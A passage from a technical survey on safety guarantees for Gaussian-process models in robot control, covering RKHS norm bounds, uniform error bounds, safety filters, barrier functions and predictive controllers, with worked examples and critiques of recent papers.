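- The term 2 ln(1/δ) is the price of confidence. It rises from 6.0 to 13.8 when the designer asks for 99.9% instead of 95%.
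- The last term measures how informative the data are. It grows with every new point, but only slowly if the points lie close together.

The bound holds for all numbers of data points at once, so a robot can keep learning without adding to the risk δ. (The 2024 paper by Fiedler and colleagues omits a square root on the determinant, evidently a misprint.)

The RKHS norm has a simple formula for a weighted sum of kernel curves. If g(x) = Σᵢ cᵢk(x, xᵢ), then

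‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The other functions in the space are limits of such sums. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, |g(x)| is at most ‖g‖·√κ, so B also bounds |g(x)| in units of the prior standard deviation.

In the two-point model, the prior standard deviation is 0.2, so B = 2 means g never exceeds 0.4 in size. For δ = 0.05, the formula gives β = 2 + 2.99 = 4.99. At x = 0, where σ(x) is 0.086, the error bound is 0.43. This is looser than the limit of 0.4 that B alone puts on g, so the two data points do not improve the guarantee there. With 100 transitions that all start at x = 0, the error bound at that point falls to 0.055.

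The premise is strong enough to certify a controller without any data. The system in the design example is x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k) + g(x(k)) + w(k), with |u| ≤ 1. Suppose the noise never exceeds 0.3, and let D be the largest total disturbance. The largest robust controlled invariant interval is then ±10(1 − D).

| B | Largest possible size of g | D | Interval that is safe forever |
|---|---|---|---|
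| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | ±3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | ±1 |
| 3.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | None |

With the same input limit, the semidefinite program certified an interval of ±0.91 with a probability of 0.863 at each time. The intervals in the table are certain to be safe if B and the noise limit are correct. But an engineer who believes that B is 2 when it is really 3.5 would certify an interval of ±3, although this argument supports no interval when B is 3.5.

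### Why the norm is hard to know

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers cannot currently derive a reliable bound on the RKHS norm from typical engineering knowledge. They study safe Bayesian optimization, which tunes a controller's parameters on the real machine and tries only settings that a GP bound shows to be safe. In their experiments, norm bounds that were too low led to significant safety violations. They also found that the earlier implementations they knew of replaced the formula for β with a rule of thumb, usually β = 2, which also voids the guarantee. Scampicchio and colleagues report that β is typically chosen heuristically in predictive control too.

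The difficulty comes from how the norm weighs fine detail. Under the squared exponential kernel, a sine wave's contribution to the norm grows exponentially with the square of its frequency. A ripple whose wavelength is one length scale has about 1,600 times the norm of an equally high ripple with twice the wavelength, although its steepest slope is only twice as large. The shorter ripple would still have the larger norm if it were one thousandth as high. Engineers may know how strong an aerodynamic force can be and how quickly it changes with speed, but they can hardly rule out ripples that small.

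The norm also depends on the kernel. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, list norms for several functions under three Matérn kernels of increasing smoothness. The function sin(2πx) has norms of 4.5, 21 and 65. The function |x| has a norm of 1.5 under the least smooth kernel, but its kink at zero makes the norm infinite under the other two.

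### Lipschitz bounds instead of norms

Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety on a Lipschitz constant L and a noise limit E instead. If a measurement at x′ gives the value y, g(x) differs from y by at most E + L·|x − x′|. The GP still helps choose the next experiment, but β no longer affects safety, so the user can set it freely. In tests on synthetic functions, the method stayed safe and performed very well compared with methods that rely on the norm.

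A Lipschitz constant L is easier to relate to physics than the norm, and simulations can help estimate it. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that both L and E are unknown in practice and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm.

The bound also needs dense data. If the 550 data points of the simulated quadrotor were spread evenly over the allowed states and inputs, a typical point would be nearly three units from the closest measurement, and the error bound would have to include that distance times the Lipschitz constant. Repeated measurements at one point do not average out the noise, and they narrow the bound only if the noise comes close to its limits.

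### Estimating the norm from data

Noise-free measurements always give a lower bound on the true function's norm, because the smoothest function through the data has the smallest norm of any that fit. An upper bound needs a further assumption, since the function could ripple between the data points.

Tokmak and colleagues obtain an upper bound B on the true function's norm by comparing the function with random ones. They generate 1,000 random functions that fit the data up to noise and sort them by norm. They discard the largest norms, slightly fewer than 80 of them, and set B to the larger of the next norm and a neural network's estimate. With 99% confidence, the probability that B is at least the true function's norm is 90% or more.

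In a test on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low in only two cases. In a separate test on a function with norm 5, the standard algorithm with a guess of B = 25 stayed safe but did not find the best setting in the available time, and with B = 1 it tried unsafe settings. The new method found the best setting safely. It also tuned two parameters of a controller that balances a real pendulum, and all 30 experiments were safe.

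The guarantee assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions come from the same probability distribution. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this amounts to a prior on the true function, which essentially returns the method to the Bayesian setting. The 200 test functions do not check this assumption, because they came from a similar random construction.

Wenzel and colleagues use the speed at which the lower bound rises. Let s be the interpolant, the function of smallest norm that passes through all the data. The squared norm of the true function f then splits into two parts:

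‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖²

The first part can be computed. For Matérn and similar kernels, if f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the second part shrinks as a power of the spacing between data points. Wenzel and colleagues compute ‖s‖² on finer and finer grids, fit this power law and extrapolate to zero spacing. A second algorithm is meant to give an upper bound. For sin(2πx) under the middle kernel, the true norm is 21.192; the first algorithm gave 21.190 and the second gave 21.288. Wenzel and colleagues write that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound where the true norm was known, but their table contains one exception, an estimate of 4.49873 for a norm of 4.49880.

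The theory is exact in the limit of infinitely fine grids, and the paper calls its use with finitely many points "to some extent heuristic". The method does not cover the squared exponential kernel. The paper's grids had up to 513 points in one dimension and 81² in two. With 81 points per dimension, the quadrotor's six-dimensional region would need 280 billion measurements. The method requires noise-free data, so it suits functions that a computer can evaluate exactly. In the paper's control example, the function is the control law of a simulated chemical reactor. An error bound with the estimated norm held at all of the roughly 10,000 points checked.

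### Tighter bounds for other kinds of noise

Other work keeps the norm bound but makes the rest of the error bound less conservative. The standard formula multiplies σ(x) by β, so its allowance for noise is largest far from the data, where noise has almost no influence on the estimate. At x = 3 in the two-point model, noise typically shifts the estimate by 0.015, but σ(x) is 0.198.

In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues bound the two sources of error separately. One term is roughly B times the posterior standard deviation, and the other is proportional to the actual influence of the noise. For B = 2 and δ = 0.05, separating the terms lowers the bound at x = 3 from 0.99 to about 0.5.

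Teutsch and colleagues derive versions of the bound for Gaussian-like noise, bounded noise, noise with heavier tails, and noise with only a known variance. One version also covers noise correlated between measurements. If only the variance is known, the proof applies Chebyshev's inequality at every grid point, and the factor in the bound grows with the square root of the number of points instead of its logarithm. Fine grids then make the bound useless, so they suggest using a bound that holds only at single points or, if a limit on the size of g is known, discarding extreme measurements.

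In simulations with up to 1,000 data points, the new bounds were smaller than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every scenario, and the advantage grew as the number of input dimensions rose from one to three. An older bound by Fiedler and others was up to 7.5% smaller when there were few data points, but its factor grows with the square root of the number of data points.

Teutsch and colleagues also tested a controller that acts only if it can use the error bound to prove some input safe. They measured how often it found such an input at 1,000 test states. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound gave the lowest success rate. The new bound gave the highest rate when there were many data points, and when there were few it was at most 1.1% behind the older bound. All three bounds take the kernel and B as given, so a wrong value of B would invalidate all three.

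### Wrong hyperparameters

Both premises also require the right kernel, including its length scales and prior variance, which a fit to the data may get wrong. A length scale that is too long can break the frequentist premise. Suppose g is a single bump in the shape of a squared exponential with length scale 0.3. Under a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1, its norm is infinite, so no value of B is correct. The norm is infinite whenever the bump's length scale is less than 71% of the kernel's. In the two-point model, one could hardly tell from the data whether the length scale was 0.3 or 1.

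The fitted quadrotor models show that choosing a length scale can amount to a strong assumption about g. The norm also limits how far g can change between two points, and this limit shrinks as their correlation approaches 1. The length scales in the simulated quadrotor's model are so much larger than the allowed region that g could vary there by at most about 1.3% of its largest permitted size. A uniform bound with this kernel would look very tight, because using the kernel means assuming that the unmodelled forces are nearly the same throughout the region.

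*Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) points out that a known Lipschitz constant can help in choosing sensible hyperparameters. Another approach gradually shortens the length scale and raises B, so that the set of permitted functions eventually includes the true one. Tokmak and colleagues note that the work behind this approach gives no safety guarantee and does not establish when the set includes the true function.

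### Sampling functions until one is close to the truth

Using a uniform bound to predict many steps ahead can lose much of the bound's accuracy. The usual calculation allows the worst error at every step, even if no single function could produce all these errors. Prajapat and colleagues avoid this by drawing whole functions from the posterior. They ask how many draws it takes for at least one to be within ε of the true function everywhere.

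The derivation has three steps:

1. Let e^(−φ(ε)) be the probability that a draw from a zero-mean prior stays within ε of zero everywhere. Data only reduce the spread, so a draw from the posterior is within ε of the posterior mean with at least this probability.
2. The true function differs from the posterior mean. Moving the target from the mean to the truth lowers the probability by a factor of at most e^(−C). The number C is an upper bound on half the squared distance between the two functions, in the RKHS norm of the posterior kernel, and is computable from B and the data.
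3. Each draw is therefore close to the truth with probability at least e^(−(C+φ(ε))). The draws are independent, so the probability that all N of them miss is at most (1 − e^(−(C+φ(ε))))ᴺ.

Requiring this to be at most δ/2 gives

N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − e^(−(C+φ(ε))))

The other half of δ covers the possibility that C is too small. For δ = 0.01, the formula requires 784 draws if C + φ(ε) is 5, and 17 million if it is 15. As ε shrinks, N grows faster than any power of 1/ε for the squared exponential kernel, and exponentially in a power of 1/ε for Matérn kernels.

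The true function g must satisfy the frequentist premise ‖g‖ ≤ B. The draws lie outside the RKHS, but they only have to be close to g in value. The paper defines closeness over all of space, where a draw under the squared exponential kernel is certain to exceed any limit somewhere. The result therefore makes sense only on a bounded region.

To obtain a reachable set, Prajapat and colleagues simulate a trajectory for each draw with the same inputs and put a ball around every predicted state. If the noise is at most w̄ and the dynamics stretch distances by at most a factor L per step, the radius after k steps is, apart from a constant factor,

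(ε + w̄)·(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

One of the draws is close to the true function, so the real state stays within the balls around that draw's trajectory. The reachable set is the union of the balls around all the trajectories, so it isn't necessary to know which draw is close. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains the real state at every step simultaneously.

The radius depends heavily on L. In a simulated lane change with 51 steps, a suitable choice of distance measure reduced L to 1.0016, so the last ball was 53 times as wide as the first. With L = 1.1, it would have been 1,281 times as wide. Prajapat and colleagues computed reachable sets from 200, 20,000 and 20 million draws, and the sets became tighter with more draws. An earlier method, which assumes the worst error at each step, produced sets that grew exponentially. They were extremely wide after 14 steps and became too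 large to compute over longer horizons.

In a second simulation, a predictive controller used 70 draws to swing a pendulum upright, with a stated safety probability of 99.9%. Each round of its optimization took about 105 milliseconds, but the time step was 15 milliseconds, so the controller was not yet fast enough for that system. Prajapat and colleagues also estimated φ(ε) by counting how many draws fell within ε of the mean, so the stated probabilities depend on this estimate as well as on B.

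### A bound for a cheaper Gaussian process

Fitting an exact GP to N data points takes a number of operations proportional to N³, and many approximations reduce this number. According to Jagdt and colleagues, none of these approximations had an error bound that holds for all points at once until their method of August 2026. This method represents g by M fixed functions, which are a constant and pairs of cosines and sines whose frequencies lie on a regular grid. The fit takes about M³ operations, and each prediction takes M operations instead of N.

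The error bound has the same structure as the standard one, with two additions. The first is the remainder |g(x) − Pg(x)|, where Pg is the part of g that the chosen frequencies can represent. The second is a term in β that accounts for the remainder's effect on the fit. For an approximation of the squared exponential kernel, the remainder is at most 2B times the square root of the total weight of the omitted frequencies. Both additions go to zero as M grows. B now also determines how many frequencies are needed.

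Jagdt and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to explore its range of motion without leaving a safe region. They used 95% confidence for each of two coordinates, which gave a 90% guarantee for all times. The approximate GP collected about as much information as the exact one, and its computing time hardly changed as the number of data points increased. The researchers obtained the norm bound, B = 20, from noise-free samples of the model error, which are not available on a real robot. The tests also had only three input dimensions, and in general the number of grid frequencies needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension.

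### Comparison with the GPSSM certificate

| | GPSSM certificate | Uniform error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Premise about g | Draw from the GP prior | Draw from the prior, or RKHS norm at most B |
| Process noise | Gaussian, without a limit | Bounded, or Gaussian for a limited time |
| Hyperparameters | Exact | Exact |
| Effect of more data without refitting | Certified probability cannot rise | Posterior uncertainty shrinks where there are data |
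| Promise | Inside at each single time with probability p | Inside at all times with probability 1 − nδ |

The Bayesian uniform bound uses the same premise about g as the GPSSM certificate, so the two can be compared directly. For the simulated quadrotor with p = 0.9997, the ellipsoid that replaces the model error and the noise extends 115 prior standard deviations along each axis. The uniform bound with joint probability 0.99 confines the model error to a box that extends 10.1 posterior standard deviations along each axis and 20 at its corners, plus a small term for the grid. The noise must be added to this, but its four coordinates stay within 5.2 standard deviations at every step of a 50-second flight with probability 0.99. The model error and noise bounds together hold for the whole flight with probability at least 0.98, compared with 0.85 from the certificate and the union bound.

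At the lower probability p = 0.95, however, Chebyshev's ellipsoid extends only 8.9 standard deviations along each axis, less than the box does. A designer who can tolerate occasional exits may therefore obtain a usable GPSSM certificate where the uniform bound leaves no invariant set. Computing the GPSSM certificate also takes a few small semidefinite programs, while finding an invariant set is generally harder with a uniform bound that varies with the state.

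Data can test the premises only in part. Further flights can show whether the prediction errors have the variance the prior implies at the states the robot visits. Exact measurements can prove that a guessed B is too small, because the norm of the interpolant is a lower bound on the norm of the function, but no finite number of them can prove that B is large enough.

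## Safe sets inside filters, shields and predictive controllers

The controller that keeps a robot inside a safe set rarely does the robot's task. The feedback u = Lx, for example, only returns a quadrotor to the origin and holds it there. Designers therefore let a second controller do the task and use the safe set to limit it. A *safety filter* or *shield* checks each proposed input and substitutes a backup if it is unsafe. A *control barrier function* turns the boundary of the set into a constraint on the input. A predictive controller plans ahead, and each plan must end inside an invariant *terminal set*.

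The earlier system x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k) + e(k) with |u| ≤ 1 is enough to compare them. If the total disturbance e stays between −0.7 and 0.7, the largest robust controlled invariant interval is [−3, 3].

### A filter that checks one step ahead

The simplest filter accepts an input only if every possible next state lies in the invariant set. In the example, this means |1.1x + u| ≤ 2.3. When |x| is below 1.18, the filter accepts any input from the task controller. At x = 2 it accepts inputs up to 0.1, and at x = 3 it accepts only full braking, u = −1.

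An admissible input always exists because the set is controlled invariant under the same input limits. The proof assumes nothing about the task controller, so it can be an unverified neural network.

The same check could decide when the certified backup takes over in the 2024 quadrotor tests. The simulated quadrotor's certificate reserves 3.8% of the ellipsoid's width for the correction, the model error and the noise. A filter could therefore accept any input within the motors' limits for which Ax + Bu lies in the ellipsoid shrunk to 96.2% of its width. The backup's own input always passes this test. But the per-time guarantee does not cover flight under another controller, so the exit risks of individual steps add up.

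### Shields that look further ahead

A one-step check confines the robot to the invariant set that the designer has verified, which may be small. A state outside this set is still safe if the backup can return the robot to the set without hitting anything. Suppose the walls in the example are at ±5 and the designer has verified only the interval ±2, with full braking as the backup. From a state between 2 and 3, each step of braking multiplies the distance to 3 by at least 1.1, so the backup returns the robot to ±2 within N steps from any state with |x| ≤ 3 − 1.1⁻ᴺ. Looking 10 steps ahead enlarges the usable interval to ±2.61, and looking 50 steps ahead enlarges it to ±2.99.

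*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a task by trial and error. A GP learns the robot's dynamics from the same trials. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the robot took the network's action once and then followed a linear backup controller for N steps. The prediction is a series of Gaussian ellipsoids. If they all lie in the safe set and the last one lies in a known invariant set, the robot takes the network's action. Otherwise, it follows the backup controller.

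If each accepted action carries a risk of at most εₜ that the backup would fail, the total risk over a whole run is at most the sum of the εₜ. With εₜ = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the run is safe with probability at least 0.90. If εₜ shrinks in proportion to 1/(t+1)², the sum is finite, so the guarantee can also cover an infinite run, provided the disturbances are bounded.

The main assumption is that the designer already has a backup controller and a set that is invariant for the real robot. Goodall includes Gaussian sensor noise in the model, and under a linear backup controller without input limits, no bounded set is invariant for every value that noise can take. The prediction also uses moment matching, so it relies on the independence assumption.

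The ellipsoids are also too small for the permitted risk, because Goodall scales them with the quantile of a one-dimensional Gaussian. For a risk of 0.00001, they extend 4.3 standard deviations, and in four dimensions an ellipsoid of that size holds 99.89% of the probability instead of 99.999%. In the largest test, which had 11 dimensions and a permitted risk of 0.0001, the ellipsoid holds only about 76%.

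The consequences are milder than these figures suggest. If an ellipsoid of this size lies entirely on the safe side of a flat wall, the risk of crossing that wall is limited to the intended value. Risks add up across walls and steps, so the designer can divide the permitted risk by the number of walls times the number of steps. For a box with eight walls and a recovery of 100 steps, this makes the ellipsoids about a third wider.

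The calculation also assumes that the predicted states are Gaussian. In one obstacle task, the states failed Goodall's tests of this assumption at 13 of 21 time steps, including the last nine. The deviations were small, but 5,000 samples per step are too few to tell us much about events with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

The experiments covered ten simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and steering around obstacles. At the end of training, the shielded system had no violations in any of them. Some violations occurred early in training, when the GP was still poorly calibrated.

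Keeping the system safe had drawbacks in some tasks. When the cart had to move at a target speed while balancing the pole, the shielded system earned an average reward of 31. A learner that only penalizes violations earned 171 but was safe in 81% of runs. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for doing so, but the network never controlled it. The backup for this task came from a linearization of the simulator, and a designer who didn't know the dynamics would not have that linearization.

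A single check for the cart took 0.75 seconds when looking 5 steps ahead and 6.5 seconds when looking 100 steps ahead, with 1,000 data points. A robot that updates its commands ten times per second cannot wait that long. Sampling trajectories instead of computing ellipsoids would be slower still at this level of safety. By the formula that Goodall cites, verifying a risk of 0.00001 with 99% confidence takes about 460,000 samples per check. (The paper gives 46,000, which is the number for a risk of 0.0001.)

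### Barrier functions as constraints on the input

A control barrier function h is positive inside a set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller must choose an input for which

h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x(k))

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, this is the one-step check again. With a smaller γ, the state may use up at most the share γ of its remaining distance to the boundary in one step, so braking starts earlier. In the example, take h(x) = 3 − |x| and require the condition for every disturbance. At x = 2, γ = 1 allows inputs up to 0.1, while γ = 0.5 requires an input of −0.4 or less.

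The controller then applies the admissible input closest to the one the task controller proposed. The GP predicts x(k+1) and provides a margin for the prediction error.

A function h is a valid barrier function only if, at every state in the set, some input within the limits satisfies the condition. Suppose there is a wall at 4 and the designer uses h(x) = 4 − |x| with γ = 1. The condition has a solution up to |x| = 3.91, but beyond |x| = 3 the worst disturbance pushes the state outwards even under full braking, so a solution now does not guarantee one at later steps. Verifying an invariant set first, for instance with a semidefinite program, avoids this problem.

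In 2018, Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt used barrier functions to learn a quadrotor's dynamics safely. Like several later methods, theirs assumed that the unknown part of the dynamics depends only on the state. A wrong value for the vehicle's mass violates this assumption because the resulting model error also depends on thrust.

*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption and reuses the 2018 quadrotor model. It replaces the exact GP with 100 random sine and cosine functions of the state, combined so that the prediction is linear in the input. The barrier condition then becomes a convex constraint, and finding the closest admissible input takes about 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 milliseconds for a model that is not linear in the input.

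Because such approximations tend to underestimate their uncertainty, the margin comes from observed errors instead. At each step, the controller records the gap between the predicted and the actual value of the barrier condition, and it sets the margin to a size that only a share αₖ of past gaps exceeded. It then adjusts this share by the rule

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + δ(α − eₖ)

where α is the target, δ is a small step size, and eₖ is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise. Adding up K of these updates shows what the rule achieves:

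average of eₖ = α + (α₁ − αₖ₊₁)/(δK), with k = K in the last term

If the adjusted share stays bounded, the last term goes to zero as K grows. With α = 0.02, the margin is then too small in 2% of steps in the long run. Zhou and colleagues claim a probability of at least 98% at each step, which this rule alone does not ensure, because the errors could cluster where the robot is closest to the boundary.

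In the simulations, a run counted as safe if h stayed positive through all training episodes. The table shows the share of 100 runs that were safe.

| Controller | Cart with pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier function | 0% | 0% |
| Barrier function without margin | 19% | 0% |
| Barrier function with margin | 100% | 98% |

The program includes input limits, but the published algorithm specifies no fallback for when the program has no solution. The cart's safe set is the ellipse (p/2.5)² + (v/3)² ≤ 1, where p is position and v is velocity. To stay inside it near p = 2.5, the cart must be able to brake at 3.6 m/s². Zhou and colleagues do not prove that the cart can do this from every state in the set, including those where the pole is already tilting.

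*Controller for Incremental Input-to-State Practical Stabilization of Partially Unknown Systems* (Sangeerth, Sundarsingh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the optimization with a formula. The controller cancels the GP's estimate of the unknown forces and adds linear feedback. If the predicted motion violates the barrier condition, the formula adds the smallest acceleration needed to satisfy the condition.

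Errors in the GP can still push the state across the boundary, so the proof uses a larger set, h ≥ −d, where d is a uniform error bound multiplied by the greatest sensitivity of h to velocity. The state stays in this larger set at all times with the probability that the error bound holds. The model has no process noise.

In Sangeerth and colleagues' example, a simulated arm with two joints and 800 training samples, the guaranteed set is almost twice as wide as the safe set in every direction, though they describe the enlargement as slight. The speed limit is 0.2 rad/s, so the sensitivity reaches 1/0.2 = 5. Multiplying this by the error bound of 0.19 gives d = 0.95, which is nearly as large as the drop in h from 1 at the centre of the safe set to 0 on its boundary.

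The formula also does not account for the motors' limits. At the start of one simulated run, the required acceleration of the first joint is about 1,100 rad/s². The correction divides by the sensitivity of h to velocity, so the required acceleration can be even higher where this sensitivity is close to zero. A real motor would saturate, and the invariance proof would no longer apply.

### Plans that end in a terminal set

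A predictive controller's plan may satisfy every limit and still end with the robot moving fast towards a wall just beyond the planning horizon. To prevent this, each plan must end in a terminal set, a set of states from which a simple known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.

This requirement also ensures that once one admissible plan exists, another exists at every later step. Control theorists call this property *recursive feasibility*. Dropping the input that the robot has just applied from the current plan and adding one input from the terminal controller at the end gives a valid plan for the next step. With an uncertain model, recursive feasibility requires a plan that allows for every disturbance within the bounds.

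Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, surround the planned trajectory z with a tube that contains the real one. They first use linear matrix inequalities to find a feedback rule and a measure of distance in which neighbouring trajectories approach each other at a rate ρ. During planning, the tube's radius r then follows a single equation:

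dr/dt = −(ρ − L)·r + G·w(z) + E

The term w(z) is the GP's uniform error bound at the planned state, E covers bounded disturbances such as wind, and L accounts for how quickly the unknown force can change with the state. The factor G converts the force error into the chosen measure of distance. If w is constant and ρ is greater than L, the tube's radius levels off at (G·w + E)/(ρ − L). An earlier method that linearized the dynamics at each step produced a tube that grew exponentially, and its computation failed after about one second of predicted flight.

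The planner tightens every state and input limit in proportion to r. In the simplest design, a plan must end at the target state with the tube no longer growing and all the tightened limits still satisfied. If the first planning problem has a solution, the robot satisfies the limits at all times with the probability that the error bound holds.

New data could invalidate this argument, because an updated GP may be inconsistent with the model used for the previous plan. Dubied and colleagues therefore keep several versions of the GP and intersect their error bounds. If the bounds on the unknown force are 0.10 to 0.20 in one version and 0.15 to 0.25 in the next, the planner uses 0.15 to 0.20. The planner can also mix the old and new estimates, so the old plan remains available.

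They tested the method on a simulated planar quadrotor with six state coordinates, flying over a hill where the airflow near the ground produces an unknown force. The GP started with 52 measurements. Updating it in flight brought the quadrotor to the terminal set 6% sooner and reduced the tracking cost by 9%.

The simulation did not test the stated guarantee. It assumed a value of 3 for the factor β in the error bound and took the limits on the force's slope from the true function. The solver also used soft constraints, which allow violations at a penalty. Computing time is another obstacle, because the controller has to act every 150 milliseconds and one solver iteration took 51 milliseconds with a fixed GP and 89 with updates. That leaves time for only one or two iterations, while each plan could take up to 50.

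A tube can also come from the controller that tracks the plan. Colombo, Beckers and Giribet (2026), in *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees*, look for the lowest feedback gains that keep a quadrotor's tracking error within a chosen limit after an initial transient. In their vertical flight example, a constant error Δ in the modelled acceleration leaves a height error of Δ/h₁, where h₁ is the gain on height. To keep the height error within 0.1 m, the gain must be at least 5 if Δ is 0.5 m/s², but only 1 if a GP reduces Δ to 0.1 m/s². Lower gains make the thrust commands smoother and leave more of the motors' range unused.

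If the planned path stays further from every wall than the largest tracking error, the quadrotor avoids the walls. Colombo and colleagues assume that the commands remain within the motors' limits, so their bound does not cover motor saturation.

### Per-time constraints under unbounded noise

The tube of Dubied and colleagues requires bounded disturbances. Köhler and Zeilinger (2024), in *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems*, allow unbounded noise by requiring the constraints to hold with probability p at each time step. They assume known dynamics and independent, zero-mean noise with bounded variance, and they do not use a GP.

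Their controller simulates a copy of the system that receives the same inputs but no noise. Let V be the squared distance between the real state and the copy. If the dynamics shrink V by a factor ρ < 1 per step and the noise adds at most w̄ on average, the mean of V never exceeds w̄/(1 − ρ). Markov's inequality then gives, at every step,

Pr(V ≤ w̄/((1 − ρ)(1 − p))) ≥ p

For the system x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) + w(k), where the noise w has a standard deviation of 0.5, ρ = 0.25 and w̄ = 0.25. For p = 0.95, the real state is within 2.58 of the copy, so the planner keeps the copy at least 2.58 away from the walls. If the noise is Gaussian, 1.13 is enough.

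The planner applies the safety constraints and the terminal set to the copy, and uses the measured state only in the objective it minimizes. Therefore, no gust can make the planning problem infeasible, and the inputs always stay within their limits. But the constraints also do not tighten when a gust pushes the real robot towards a wall.

The method needs a system whose trajectories approach each other under identical inputs. Two quadrotors that hover a metre apart and receive the same commands stay a metre apart, so a quadrotor would first need an inner feedback loop. That loop reacts to the noise, which makes strict input limits harder to respect. Köhler and Zeilinger use a chain of masses, springs and dampers as their example.

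A GP's model error would violate the zero-mean assumption, as it does for the GPSSM certificate. The triangle inequality that corrected that certificate also works here if distance is measured the same way at every state. It replaces w̄/(1 − ρ) with w̄/(1 − √ρ)², where w̄ now includes the mean square of the model error. For a given w̄, this multiplies the bound on V by (1 + √ρ)/(1 − √ρ), the ratio already found for a constant offset, with √ρ in place of a. None of the papers contains this extension.

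### Set size, computation and assumptions

| | Recovery shield | Barrier function | Predictive controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the robot may use | Those from which the backup returns in N steps | The chosen set, if it is controlled invariant | Those from which some plan reaches the terminal set |
| Reported computing time | 0.7 to 10 s per check | About 0.4 ms per input | 51 to 89 ms per solver iteration |
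| Designer must supply | A backup and its invariant set | A valid barrier function | A contracting feedback rule and a first feasible plan |
| If the proposed input is unsafe | The backup acts | The program finds the closest safe input, if one exists | The rest of the previous plan remains available |

No method can guarantee safety outside the largest robust controlled invariant set, which is ±3 in the scalar example, but methods differ in how much of that set they cover. A barrier function covers only the set the designer has described by a formula. A shield adds to a small verified set the states from which one fixed backup controller can return to it. A predictive controller can use any of many ways back, so it can cover more states than a shield with the same terminal set, if its tube is not too wide.

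Barrier functions need the least computation during operation because the designer has already solved the hard problem of finding an invariant set that respects the input limits. For a robot with few state coordinates and roughly linear dynamics, this set could be the ellipsoid from a semidefinite program. The same ellipsoid could also serve as the invariant set of a shield or the terminal set of a predictive controller.

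The tests of these methods described above were all simulations. Dubied and colleagues cite GP-based predictive controllers that have driven a racing car, a ground robot and a quadrotor, but note that such methods largely lack guarantees that constraints will be satisfied. The 2024 quadrotor flight, however, used a certified set on real hardware. Zhou and colleagues, whose program is fast enough for most robots, say their next step is to move to physical platforms.

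## Collecting data without leaving the safe set

Safety filters and predictive controllers keep a robot inside a set that the designer has already certified as safe. This set is small when the model is poor. Improving the model requires measurements from outside the set, but the designer can't certify that the robot may go there until the model improves. Safe exploration methods solve this problem by starting from a small set that is safe even under the poor model and enlarging it step by step.

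### How measurements enlarge a certified set

The earlier system, x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k) + g(x(k)) + w(k), has |u| ≤ 1, noise of at most 0.3 and walls at ±5. If the RKHS norm of g is at most 3 and the prior standard deviation is 0.2, |g| can be as large as 0.6, and without data the designer can certify only the interval ±1. To certify a wider interval ±r, the designer must show that full braking at its edge keeps the robot inside, which requires |g| to be at most 0.7 − 0.1r there. For r = 2 the limit is 0.5, but the robot is not allowed to go to x = 2 to measure g.

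Measurements at x = 1 help because the norm limits how fast g can change. Suppose g is actually zero, and the robot measures it at both ends of the interval often enough for the noise to average out. With a length scale of 1, |g| at a distance d beyond a measured end is then at most 0.6·√(1 − e^(−d²)). This bound is low enough to certify the interval ±2.1. Repeating the measurements at each new pair of ends extends the interval to ±2.9, ±3.5, ±4.0, ±4.5 and ±4.8, and the seventh round reaches the walls.

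Most methods follow the same loop:

1. Compute the set that the current model can certify.
2. Steer the robot to the most uncertain point that it can safely reach.
3. Update the GP with the new measurements.
4. Compute the certified set again, and stop when no reachable point is uncertain enough to matter.

The semidefinite program's certificate cannot drive this loop unless the designer refits its linear part, because data alone never raise its certified probability.

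Because a robot with momentum also needs a way back, *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) adds a state to the safe set only if the robot can travel there from the current set and back without passing through states that may be unsafe.

### Plans that are safe under every remaining model

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, apply the loop to plans instead of single states. Let Fₙ be the set of functions that lie within the GP's error bounds after every update up to the n-th. A plan is *pessimistically safe* if, for every function in Fₙ and every disturbance within the noise bound, it satisfies all constraints for H steps and ends in a known invariant set. The pessimistic safe set contains the states from which such a plan exists. A plan is *optimistically safe* if it meets the same conditions, with a margin ε, for at least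 one function in Fₙ. New data remove functions from Fₙ, so more plans become pessimistically safe and fewer remain optimistically safe.

Maximum safe exploration means that the pessimistically safe plans eventually include every plan that is safe for the true dynamics with margin ε and that the robot could discover safely. The last condition excludes plans that are not connected to the known ones by a continuous series of safe plans. For example, a vehicle might be able to stop before a ditch or clear it at full speed, but it cannot safely learn to jump by driving a little faster each time, because every speed in between ends in the ditch.

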